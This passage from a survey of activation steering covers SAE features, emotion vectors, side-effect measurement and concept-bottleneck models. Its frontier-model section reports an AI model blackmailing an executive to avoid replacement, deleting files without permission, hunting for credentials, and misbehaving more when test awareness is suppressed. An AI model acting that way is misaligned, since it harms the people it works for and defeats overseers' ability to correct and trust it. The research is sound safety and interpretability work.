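- finding the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words
- completing rules with invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin"
- translating a word after seeing a few examples, which also needs knowledge from training

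For each task, they used 50,000 examples that the model answered correctly. They kept features that were active in at least 90% of the examples and in nearly all the prompt templates. This gave 239 selections across the four tasks and three SAEs, with some features selected for more than one task.

Removing a task's whole set of features lowered the model's accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, by 4 to 82 percentage points. For the label task, removing nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When Hoang and colleagues instead removed nine other features with similar activations, accuracy averaged 93.6% over 20 tries.

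The next table gives the share of features in each class.

| Class | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Axis or mixture | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Low-dimensional | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| No class fits | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

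Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features were rays. The two kinds of feature differ mainly in how often their effects stay within a few dimensions. Of the 80 pointer-like features that fit a class, 93% were diffuse, compared with 38% to 63% of the value-like ones, depending on the SAE. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be easy to interpret and matter to the model's answers even if it doesn't give a stable direction for steering.

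How the features were selected probably contributed to both results. The pointer-like features had to be active across many different answers, so some spread in their effects was already likely. The value-like features came from a trained mask, not from labels, so the 10,632 may include many with no clear connection to countries. Rays being rare among them is therefore weak evidence about a carefully chosen feature with a good label.

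A feature can fail the test for a ray and still change the target behaviour reliably. Suppose every effect includes the same drop in the logit of "France", plus changes to other tokens that are twice as large in total and differ from context to context. If these other changes are at right angles to the drop and to each other, the average cosine is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, far below 0.80, even though the drop for "France" is the same every time. A researcher who has predicted a change in particular words should measure the change in those words in each context, and use the shape of the cloud to see how much the rest of the effect varies.

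The study covers only next-token effects at one layer of one small model. It removes features at their ordinary activations. Holding a feature at several times its maximum activation might make its effects more similar across prompts, but Hoang and colleagues did not test this.

### Concept edits on frontier models

Anthropic has published results from several edits on much larger models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used dense vectors for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and computed a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories.

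The researchers then tested whether the vectors change what the model prefers. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and they turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They also measured how strongly each activity activated each emotion vector. They then applied 35 of the vectors, one at a time, to the words describing half of the activities, and left the other half unedited as a control. They set the strength of each edit to half the average norm of the residual stream.

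The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the edited activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance against a rival before the edit would then win about 77% or 15% of the time. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of the edit had a correlation of 0.85 with how that emotion related to the model's preferences before any edit. This is good evidence that the average effect of such an edit is predictable. However, the figures are averages over activities, so they don't show how many activities moved the wrong way. The test also compared only the logits of two answer letters.

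The researchers also tested the vectors on a more complex behaviour, blackmail. In a fictional workplace scenario, the model learns that an executive involved in replacing it is having an affair. IT Brief New Zealand reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of cases. The "desperate" vector raised this rate and the "calm" vector lowered it.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes edits meant to explain why an early version sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and let the model continue. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and vectors for frustration and paranoia made them rarer. Anthropic calls the result somewhat unexpected and suggests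 that the positive emotions led the model to act without stopping to think. Someone who had seen only the blackmail result might have predicted that calmness would make the model safer here too.

In another experiment in the system card, the researchers suppressed three dense vectors related to the model's awareness of being tested, at a strength of a tenth of the average length of the stream. As controls, they suppressed vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing test awareness moderately increased the average score for misaligned behaviour, while the control vectors had smaller or no clear effects. The increase was largest for cooperation with human misuse and small for deception, where no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

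The clearest reversal involves an SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". In one transcript, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and searched the computer's running processes for them. A moderate positive push on the feature strongly reduced this searching, although the label suggests the opposite effect. The model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. A negative push also reduced the searching, but the model then carried on with the task by ordinary means. The rate of searching alone would not distinguish the two edits from each other or from general damage to the model. The difference between refusing and carrying on is better evidence that the feature's direction matters, and the text was still coherent at these strengths.

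In some other settings, moderately raising the feature made the misaligned action more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. If so, the label correctly identifies the subject, but whether raising the feature encourages or prevents the action depends on the context and the strength.

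## Measuring side effects

An edit can have the predicted effect on every prompt and still make the model worse at something else. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, distinguishes *efficacy*, whether an edit changes the target behaviour, from *specificity*, whether it changes only that behaviour. Nobody can check everything else a model does, so a researcher has to decide beforehand what else to check. The table shows four kinds of side effect, using the feature labelled "the sea" as an example.

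| Side effect | Example | Measure | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | More mistakes in arithmetic | Accuracy with and without the edit | Questions with known answers, unrelated to the sea |
| Change in a related concept | More lakes and rivers | A judge's rating for each related concept | The story prompts, and others about lakes and rivers |
| Change in unrelated behaviour | More flattering answers | A judge's rating or a count | Prompts that give the behaviour a chance to appear |
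| Change in other features | A feature for dates becomes more active | SAE activations with and without the edit | Ordinary text, or text from the edited model |

Whether a related concept counts as a side effect depends on the prediction. In the earlier example, the target behaviour includes ships but not lakes.

### Anthropic's study of social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model used in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration five months earlier. The researchers ran the same tests on 29 features related to social bias and political views.

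Anthropic's researchers first tested for lost ability, using MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They tried strengths from −20 to 20, measured in multiples of the feature's maximum activation, as in the earlier paper. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5, a range Anthropic calls the "sweet spot", and dropped sharply outside it. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so they could have missed small losses within the sweet spot.

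Some features had large off-target effects even within this range. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of nine kinds of social bias. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age.

Steering with a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected from its label. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while steering with the immigration feature changed that share by only 3.9 points. This may be partly because the immigration feature is narrower than its short name implies. It fires on the idea of immigrants taking jobs from native workers, according to the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024).

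The appendix also shows that prompts have similar off-target effects. The model chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time when the researchers told it that it generally opposed abortion, compared with 16% when they said it generally supported abortion rights. Neither prompt mentions immigration. The model has probably learned from human writing that these opinions tend to go together, so an edit that changed only one would have to be more specific than a plain instruction.

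The "gender bias awareness" result also shows how little some labels predict. As the researchers point out, such a label names a topic but not the direction of the effect. Awareness of bias could make a model less biased, or more attention to gender could make it more biased. Anthropic treats the rise in gender bias as an on-target effect, but a fall would have fitted the label at least as well.

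Two other features had the effects expected from their labels. Raising "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. A neutrality feature reduced all nine kinds of bias but slightly lowered accuracy.

### A refusal feature that made arithmetic worse

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and collected the features, fewer than 100, that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped these features to 12 and kept the one that most reliably increased refusals on a sample of 250 prompts.

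The table compares clamping this feature at two raw activation values against using a system prompt with an instruction to consider safety. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them written to trick the model. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Measure | No edit | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
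| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

When O'Brien and colleagues edited a refusal feature, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, fell by more than half. Unlike an increase in refusals of safe prompts, this side effect would not be expected from a refusal feature. They found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was attempting the questions and getting them wrong. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other, so part of the drop in its MMLU score may reflect a preference for that letter rather than lost knowledge. Such a preference can't explain the drop on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number.

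To test whether refusal was the problem, the researchers also amplified a feature for Western philosophy. This could lower accuracy even more, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage is therefore not specific to safety features. It may come mainly from the size of the edit. Random edits of the same size would help test this. Clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B did similar damage, lowering GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%.

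### When an overall score hides the damage

With several benchmarks, it is tempting to combine the results into one number. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use eleven measures of side effects, which cover fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals, among others. For a measure where higher is better, the loss is

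$$d = \frac{x_0 - x_\alpha}{s}$$

where $x_0$ is the score without the edit, $x_\alpha$ the score with it, and $s$ the width of the scale. For measures where lower is better, they reverse the sign. The composite score is the average of the eleven losses, so 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the scale.

One study compared 23 methods, including ones that use SAE features, on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Stronger edits generally made the models express the concept more and caused more side effects. Any activation-editing method that made the models express the concept more than the study's main prompting method did also had a worse composite score.

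An average over eleven measures can hide a serious failure. If accuracy in mathematics fell by 55 percentage points and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.05. The suite uses 20 MMLU questions per concept, which is plenty for an average over 500 concepts. For a single feature, though, each question changes accuracy by five percentage points, so a test of one label needs many more questions.

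Side effects also depend on the language of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, a difference-in-means vector raised the concept rating by 0.31 points out of 2, both in English and in four other languages. Relevance fell by 0.27 points in English but by 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. Checks for side effects therefore need varied prompts as much as tests of the target behaviour do. The comparison excludes the SAE methods because their overall effect was too small.

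A combined score can improve for the wrong reason. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) used edits to reduce social stereotypes. The edits suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models they mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, and the combined scores hid this. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes activations for different behaviours overlap more.

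A bias score can improve even when an edit makes a model give more stereotyped answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are stereotyped, 20 are relevant but not stereotyped, and 20 are unrelated to the question. The score averages the share of answers that are relevant (80%) with the share of relevant answers that avoid the stereotype (25%), which gives 52.5%. If an edit eliminates unrelated answers, so that 75 are stereotyped and 25 are relevant but not stereotyped, the score rises to 62.5%. Reporting the three counts separately would show the increase in stereotyped answers.

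### Effects on related and unrelated behaviour

For related concepts, a judge can compare edited and unedited answers to the same question. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, did this for questions about climate policy. They used dense vectors to make Llama 3.2 3B put more emphasis on one of four values, such as social justice or duties to future generations. Judges then decided which answer emphasised each value more. The researchers define

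$$\text{net effect} = \text{target effect} - \text{spillover}$$

The target effect is how often the edited answer wins on the intended value, and the spillover is its average win rate on the other three values. An edit that does nothing should score about 50% on both.

Ordinary difference vectors had a target effect of 55.2% and a spillover of 49.4%. Correcting for the overlap between the vectors changed these to 56.8% and 42.9%, which raised the net effect (the difference between the two) from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. Pan and colleagues describe this as reducing leakage into other values. But at a spillover of 49.4%, the other values were already, on average, no more prominent than without an edit. Most of the gain came from making them less prominent than normal, which is a side effect if the aim is to leave them alone. The target effect and spillover are therefore more informative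 than the net effect.

 

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for side effects across 67 behaviours, including initiative, thoroughness and the disclosure of uncertainty. They steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with dense vectors. Since a side effect can appear only if the prompt allows it, they wrote six sets of 16 prompts, including coding tasks, angry complaints and borderline harmful requests. They generated 20 answers per prompt across five steering strengths, all within the range where the text remained sound. A judge rated every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

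Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so at these moderate strengths the side effects depended on the direction of the edit. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse.

Side effects between two behaviours often depended on which one the researchers edited. In Gemma 3 4B, an edit for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but an edit for disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict such reversals, and it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. A small cosine between an edit's vector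 and a refusal vector is therefore weak evidence that the edit won't change refusals.

### Changes in other features

An SAE can also measure side effects that nobody thought to put on a list. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, generated text from Gemma 2 2B with and without an edit, ran the finished text through the model again and recorded the SAE's activations. The effect of the edit is the list of differences

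$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{edited}}[f(\mathbf{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unedited}}[f(\mathbf{x})]$$

averaged over all texts and tokens. They did this for each of 16,384 features, with 896 texts of 32 tokens per feature. In one example, which they chose because it was striking, a feature that fires on months made the model write the digits of years. The feature fires only when a month follows a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. The largest change was in a feature with no clear meaning that is active on 45% of tokens, so a list of changed features can be hard to interpret.

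Their method, *SAE-Targeted Steering*, uses these measurements to build a better vector. They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, each scaled to raise the model's cross-entropy by 0.5 nats, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects of a vector $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{v}M + \mathbf{b}$$

The column $M_j$ gives the direction that most increases feature $j$ in the text, and $\mathbf{b}$ is the part of the prediction that is the same for every vector. The new vector for feature $j$ is

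$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{M\mathbf{b}}{\|M\mathbf{b}\|}$$

rescaled to length one. Subtracting the right-hand term counteracts the changes that edits tend to have in common. It doesn't hold every other feature fixed, so side effects particular to the target can remain.

Chalnev and colleagues tested the method on nine topics. They multiplied a judge's scores for topic and coherence, each between 0 and 1. At the best strength for each topic, the new vectors averaged 0.36, difference-in-means vectors 0.22, and the SAE features' own directions 0.13. For London, the new vector scored 0.54 and the feature's own direction 0.01. At very high strengths, however, the new vector made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

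These scores measure topic and coherence, so they don't directly show that fewer unrelated features changed. The method also replaces a feature's own direction with one built to produce text that activates the feature, so it doesn't test whether the original direction does what its label suggests.

### Predicting side effects before an edit

Measuring every feature this way takes a lot of computing, so it would help to know in advance which features are likely to cause side effects. Duan's *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tests whether this can be predicted, using 300 features from an existing SAE for each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

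Duan adds each feature's direction once, with a multiplier of 1, at the last token of a 48-token passage from Wikipedia. The passages include some that activate the feature strongly, some chosen at random and some where it is weak or off. If $\Delta_i$ is the resulting change in the logits for passage $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ the average change, the *stability* of the feature over $n$ passages is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)$$

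A value of 1 means the logits always change in the same direction. A second version uses the absolute value of each cosine, so it ignores reversals. If an edit changes the logits in one direction in three quarters of the passages and in exactly the opposite direction in the rest, the absolute version is 1 but the signed version is 0.5. The signed version is therefore the better guide to whether an edit is predictable.

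*Collateral spread* measures how many features change at a later layer. Let $N_i$ be the number of features, out of a fixed set of frequently active ones, whose activation changes by more than 0.05. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the spread is

$$\tilde C = \frac{\sum_i N_i}{\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|}$$

Dividing by the size of the logit change prevents a feature from seeming to have few side effects just because editing it has little effect. The count includes changes one would expect from the label, such as a ship feature becoming more active after an edit to "the sea".

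The predictors can be computed without editing the model. They include how often and how strongly a feature fires, which features fire with it, and the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors. *Crowding* is the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's direction and those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. The *direct logit effect* is the list of logits that the logit lens gives for the feature's direction. The table gives the strongest single predictor of a side effect in each model.

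| Model | Predictor | What it predicts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Crowding | Number of later features changed | 0.466 |
| Pythia 70M | Size of direct logit effect | Number of later features changed | 0.391 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Length of encoder vector | Signed stability | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Size of direct logit effect | Number of later features changed | 0.464 |

The best predictor differed by model, so a rule such as "avoid crowded features" may not carry over between models. The SAEs also differed, so the difference could come from either the model or the SAE. In Llama, the directions also vary in length, so some features received a larger push, which tends to change more features.

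A linear model that combined the predictors, without using activation strength, worked better. It predicted signed stability with rank correlations of 0.55 in GPT-2, 0.59 in Pythia, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. It predicted the number of later features changed with correlations of 0.56, 0.61, 0.38 and 0.63, in the same order. The predictions are useful for ranking features but leave much of the variation unexplained.

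Duan then ranked features not used to fit the model and edited the most and least promising ones on new passages, with 25 to 32 features in each group. Stability here refers to the absolute version. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant before correcting for multiple tests.

| Model | Stability: predicted clean / messy | Collateral spread: predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
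| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 / 0.538* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803* | 0.682 / 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281* |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its difference in collateral spread was not significant after the strictest correction. That difference also became unclear when Duan doubled the strength of the edits. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had about a quarter less collateral spread, but the same selection method gave no significant benefit with a dictionary four times as large.

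A researcher with a new model would first have to edit a few hundred features to fit the predictor, which could then rank the rest. The ranking covers only the immediate effect of a single small push on logits and features, not the text the model writes. By contrast, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a push of 200 to change the voice of a Gemma 2 2B model. A feature that looks clean in Duan's test could still make a story repetitive or reduce arithmetic accuracy.

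Ong and colleagues forecast how edits affect written answers, using dense vectors rather than sparse concepts. From unedited runs, they learn how a change at one layer affects a later one, and train a classifier to recognise each behaviour at that later layer. For the large side effects they flagged, this method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. The size of a side effect depended mainly on the behaviour affected rather than the one edited. Some behaviours are therefore easily disturbed by many different edits, so a researcher with limited time can check those first.

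## Models trained with editable concepts

An SAE is fitted to a model that has already been trained and never had to use the SAE's features as separate units. This may be one reason a feature can detect a concept without causing the model to produce it. Some developers therefore train a model whose predictions pass through a layer of concepts from the start. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, writes that such a layer allows edits "with predictable effects". The effect on a single token can be predicted with simple algebra if the edit acts directly on the final step, but the effect on a whole text needs the same tests as any other edit.

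### What a linear path guarantees

Suppose a model adds up its concepts just before it computes the logits. Concept $i$ has an activation $c_i$ and a learned vector $\mathbf{k}_i$, and a vector $\mathbf{r}$ holds everything the concepts leave out. Each token $y$ has its own vector $\mathbf{w}_y$, and its logit is

$$\ell_y = \Big(\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{k}_i + \mathbf{r}\Big)\cdot \mathbf{w}_y$$

If a researcher changes $c_i$ by $\Delta$ and holds the rest fixed, all the other terms cancel:

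$$\ell'_y - \ell_y = \Delta\,(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_y)$$

Anyone with the model's weights can compute this product before making the edit. Say the concept is "the sea", the token is "ocean" and the product is 0.8. Raising the concept by 2 adds 1.6 to the logit, which multiplies the token's odds by about 4.95. If "ocean" had a probability of 2% and no other logit changes, its new probability is

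$$\frac{0.02 \times 4.95}{0.98 + 0.02 \times 4.95} \approx 9\%$$

In practice the edit also changes other logits, because the concept has a product with every token. Suppose "beach" starts at 10% and has a product of 1.2. The same edit raises "beach" to about 53%, and "ocean" reaches only about 5%. The forecast remains exact only if the researcher includes every token.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, require an interpretable model's concepts to predict how much an edit will change a logit, within a stated tolerance. The tolerance can be zero if the path from the concepts to the logits is linear. They also require that training has prepared the model for that kind of edit.

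The formula covers one prediction step. Each word the model writes changes the later logits, which the researcher can't know without running the model. The edit also adds the same amounts at every step, even after the story has mentioned the sea, so nothing in the formula stops the model from repeating "beach".

The algebra doesn't depend on the concept's name. If a vector labelled "the sea" has its largest products with words about tax, the formula will correctly predict more words about tax. Nearly the same formula holds in an ordinary model for any vector added after the last layer, except that the model rescales the result before computing the logits. Training therefore has to make each concept's effect match its name, because the algebra doesn't ensure that.

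### Concept Bottleneck LLMs

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a concept layer to a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, and trains the two together. The model's last hidden vector feeds two parallel layers. The concept layer has one neuron per concept, and training pushes each neuron to be the most active on texts with its label. The other layer has no labels and carries whatever else the model needs to write fluently. A single linear layer then maps the outputs of both layers to logits. An edit to a concept neuron therefore satisfies the derivation's assumption, with one learned weight per token in place of the product.

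If the unlabelled layer also carries the topic of the text, the final layer can bypass the concept neurons. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a small classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions uniform. They call this adversarial training and discard the classifier afterwards.

The models were trained on four datasets, with the datasets' 22 class labels as concepts. For each concept, the model wrote several 100-token texts without a prompt, with the concept's neuron set to 100 and the others to 0. A separate classifier decided whether each text belonged to the intended class. The table also shows the average success rate expected if the edit had no effect.

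| | Film reviews | Business reviews | News | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Success if the edit does nothing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| Success without adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Success with adversarial training | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Detection accuracy without it | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Detection accuracy with it | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |

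One objection to training with labels is that it can make a model look interpretable without giving the concepts any control over the output. Without adversarial training, the encyclopedia model's neurons identified the class of a text 99.3% of the time, but edits to them succeeded only 21% of the time. The versions with and without adversarial training both had a linear path from the concepts to the logits, so such a path was not enough to make edits reliable. Similarly, in a 2026 benchmark on synthetic data, a representation trained only to detect a concept barely responded to intervention. That benchmark did not test language models, so the comparison by Sun and colleagues is more relevant here.

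Adversarial training closed much of the gap, so the objection applies to label matching alone, not to every model with a concept layer. However, the test was easy because the concepts were broad, no prompt called for different text, and the edit was very strong. With a neuron set to 100, a weight of only 0.05 adds 5 to a token's logit and multiplies its odds by almost 150. Success on news topics also varied between models, at 90% in Llama 2 13B and 62% in Mistral 7B.

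Sun and colleagues compared the concept-layer model with an ordinary finetuned Llama, which they marked as not steerable. They did not try steering the Llama by prompting it, adding a difference-in-means vector or editing SAE features, so the results don't show that the concept layer works better than these methods.

Training took about as long as ordinary finetuning. The perplexity of the generated text, measured with a pretrained Llama 3 8B, rose from 6.6 to 13.0 for business reviews and from 12.5 to 18.3 for news, but fell from 41.5 to 37.6 for encyclopedia entries. Sun and colleagues consider such differences harmless because the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can reach about 500. Repetitive text can also have a low perplexity, so these figures aren't enough to judge the text's quality.

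They also built a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two of them detect whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two make the reply benign or toxic. Detection was 99.96% accurate, and the replies followed the edits 91% of the time. Because separate neurons detect the request and control the reply, no label has to describe both what activates a neuron and how that neuron affects the reply.

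### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs built a concept module into Steerling-8B and trained it together with the rest of the model from the beginning. The model fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. An automatic pipeline tagged its training text with 33,732 *known concepts*, each with a name and a description. The model also learns 101,196 *unknown concepts*, which have no names in advance.

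For each token, the module works as follows.

1. The model's layers produce a hidden vector $\mathbf{h}$.
2. One small network gives every known concept an activation between 0 and 1, and another does the same for the unknown concepts.
3. The module multiplies each concept's learned vector by its activation. It adds up the results to get $\hat{\mathbf{k}}$ for the known concepts and $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ for the unknown ones.
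4. It computes the *residual*, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{k}} - \hat{\mathbf{u}}$, which is everything the concepts have missed.
5. It adds the three parts together and passes the sum to the linear layer that computes the logits.

The three parts always add up to $\mathbf{h}$, so the module doesn't alter an unedited prediction. An SAE with its error added back has the same property. Unlike an SAE, Steerling learns its concept vectors along with the rest of the model, and training randomly removes parts of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it. Madsen and colleagues also tried a small model with no residual, which forced everything through the concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the residual.

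The derivation assumes that the residual stays fixed when a known concept's activation is changed. If the program recomputed the residual after the edit, the residual would cancel the change and the output would stay the same. Activations can't exceed 1, so a rise of 2 is outside their normal range. Switching a concept fully on, from 0 to 1, would raise the token's probability in the earlier example from 2% to about 4%.

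The steering method that Madsen and colleagues tested uses more than this path, because it adds the concept's vector to the hidden state at every masked position in each layer from a chosen one onwards. They use the linear formula to set the strength so that the largest direct change in any logit equals a fixed target. The formula doesn't include how later layers process the added vector, so the effect is as hard to derive in advance as that of an SAE edit in a middle layer.

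The formula helps predict one side effect. Subtracting a concept lowers the logits of tokens with a positive product, but it also raises the logits of tokens with a negative product. For a concept about academic publishing, plain subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only the positive products from the logits.

### Steering scores before and after training for edits

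In February 2026, Nguyen tested an early version of the method on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Madsen and colleagues later used 72 randomly chosen concepts and a single fixed prompt. In both tests, a judge rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Test | Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | No edit | 0.015 | 1.633 |
| Nguyen | Edit | 0.783 | 1.371 |
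| Madsen and colleagues, after pretraining | No edit | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| Madsen and colleagues, after pretraining | Prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Madsen and colleagues, after pretraining | Edit | 1.072 | 0.972 |
| Madsen and colleagues, after further training | Edit | 1.247 | 1.064 |

The two tests used different set-ups, so the higher concept scores in the later one aren't evidence that the method improved. After pretraining, the edit produced more of the concept than a prompt did, but the text was much worse. The later test also used only one prompt, so it doesn't establish whether the effect holds for other prompts.

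About a third of the concepts stayed inactive at every strength, even though the researchers were adding those concepts' own vectors. The network that detects a concept had not learned to recognise the vector that represents it, a kind of mismatch that can also occur between an SAE's encoder and decoder. Madsen and colleagues explain that pretraining had included no such edits, so by their own standard, training had not prepared the model for this one.

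They therefore added edits to the next stage of training. Using about 400 million tokens of text in which each token has its own concept tags, they injected a concept's vector at the tokens that express the concept and added two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{respond}} = -\log k_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{express}} = -\log \sum_{y \in T_c} p_y$$

Both penalties are averages over the edited positions. The left-hand penalty is small when the concept's activation $k_c$ is close to 1. The right-hand penalty is small when the model gives most of the probability to $T_c$, a set of words unusually common in texts about the concept. If these words have a total probability of 10%, the penalty is 2.3, and at 50% it is 0.69.

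$\mathcal{L}_{\text{express}}$ falls only if the output changes under the edit, so this training answers the objection about label matching more directly than adversarial training does. Some success is also less surprising, because the developers have trained the model to write the concept's typical words when they inject its vector. The penalties apply to individual tokens, so they don't train the model to write a good story about the sea.

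Madsen and colleagues isolated the effect of these steering phases by training the model on another 10 billion tokens with and without them. The concept score rose from 1.072 before this training to 1.244 with the phases and 1.208 without, so most of the rise came from ordinary training. The steering phases had a larger effect on quality, which was 1.139 with them and 0.989 without. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

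For the final version of the base model, the harmonic mean of the two average scores is 1.148. Prompting had reached 1.156 on the earlier version. But a harmonic mean of averages can hide texts that fail on one of the two ratings. If half the texts scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though every text failed on one rating. Computing the harmonic mean for each text before averaging gives 0.963.

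### What Steerling's labels and training cost

A known concept can also carry information that its name doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Researchers could still use the linear formula to predict how an edit would change the logits, but they couldn't predict this from the label.

To limit this leakage, the researchers replaced some of the model's own concept activations with the true labels during pretraining. In a small trial model, gradually reducing these replacements to zero didn't change language ability, but a judge rated how well the concepts' names matched the words they promote at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. Normal performance on language benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the names are right.

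The concept module accounts for 4% of Steerling's parameters, but the developers had to tag more than a trillion tokens of training text. The base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained small models with and without the module, and conclude that the module slightly changes how performance depends on computing power, and that this change doesn't grow with scale.

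Steerling's developers later finetuned it to follow instructions, without the steering penalties. The measured dependence between known and unknown concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, so the base model's steering scores may not hold for the version people would use as an assistant.

### ParityTransformer

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) build unnamed sparse features into a model. Their ParityTransformer has a sparse layer before every MLP, the part of each transformer block that processes each token separately.

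1. The sparse layer takes the vector that would normally enter the MLP and scores a small group of features, one for each coordinate. It keeps the 16 strongest.
2. Each of these leads to a fixed set of further features. The layer scores only those and keeps the 32 strongest, out of 32,768 in the dictionary.
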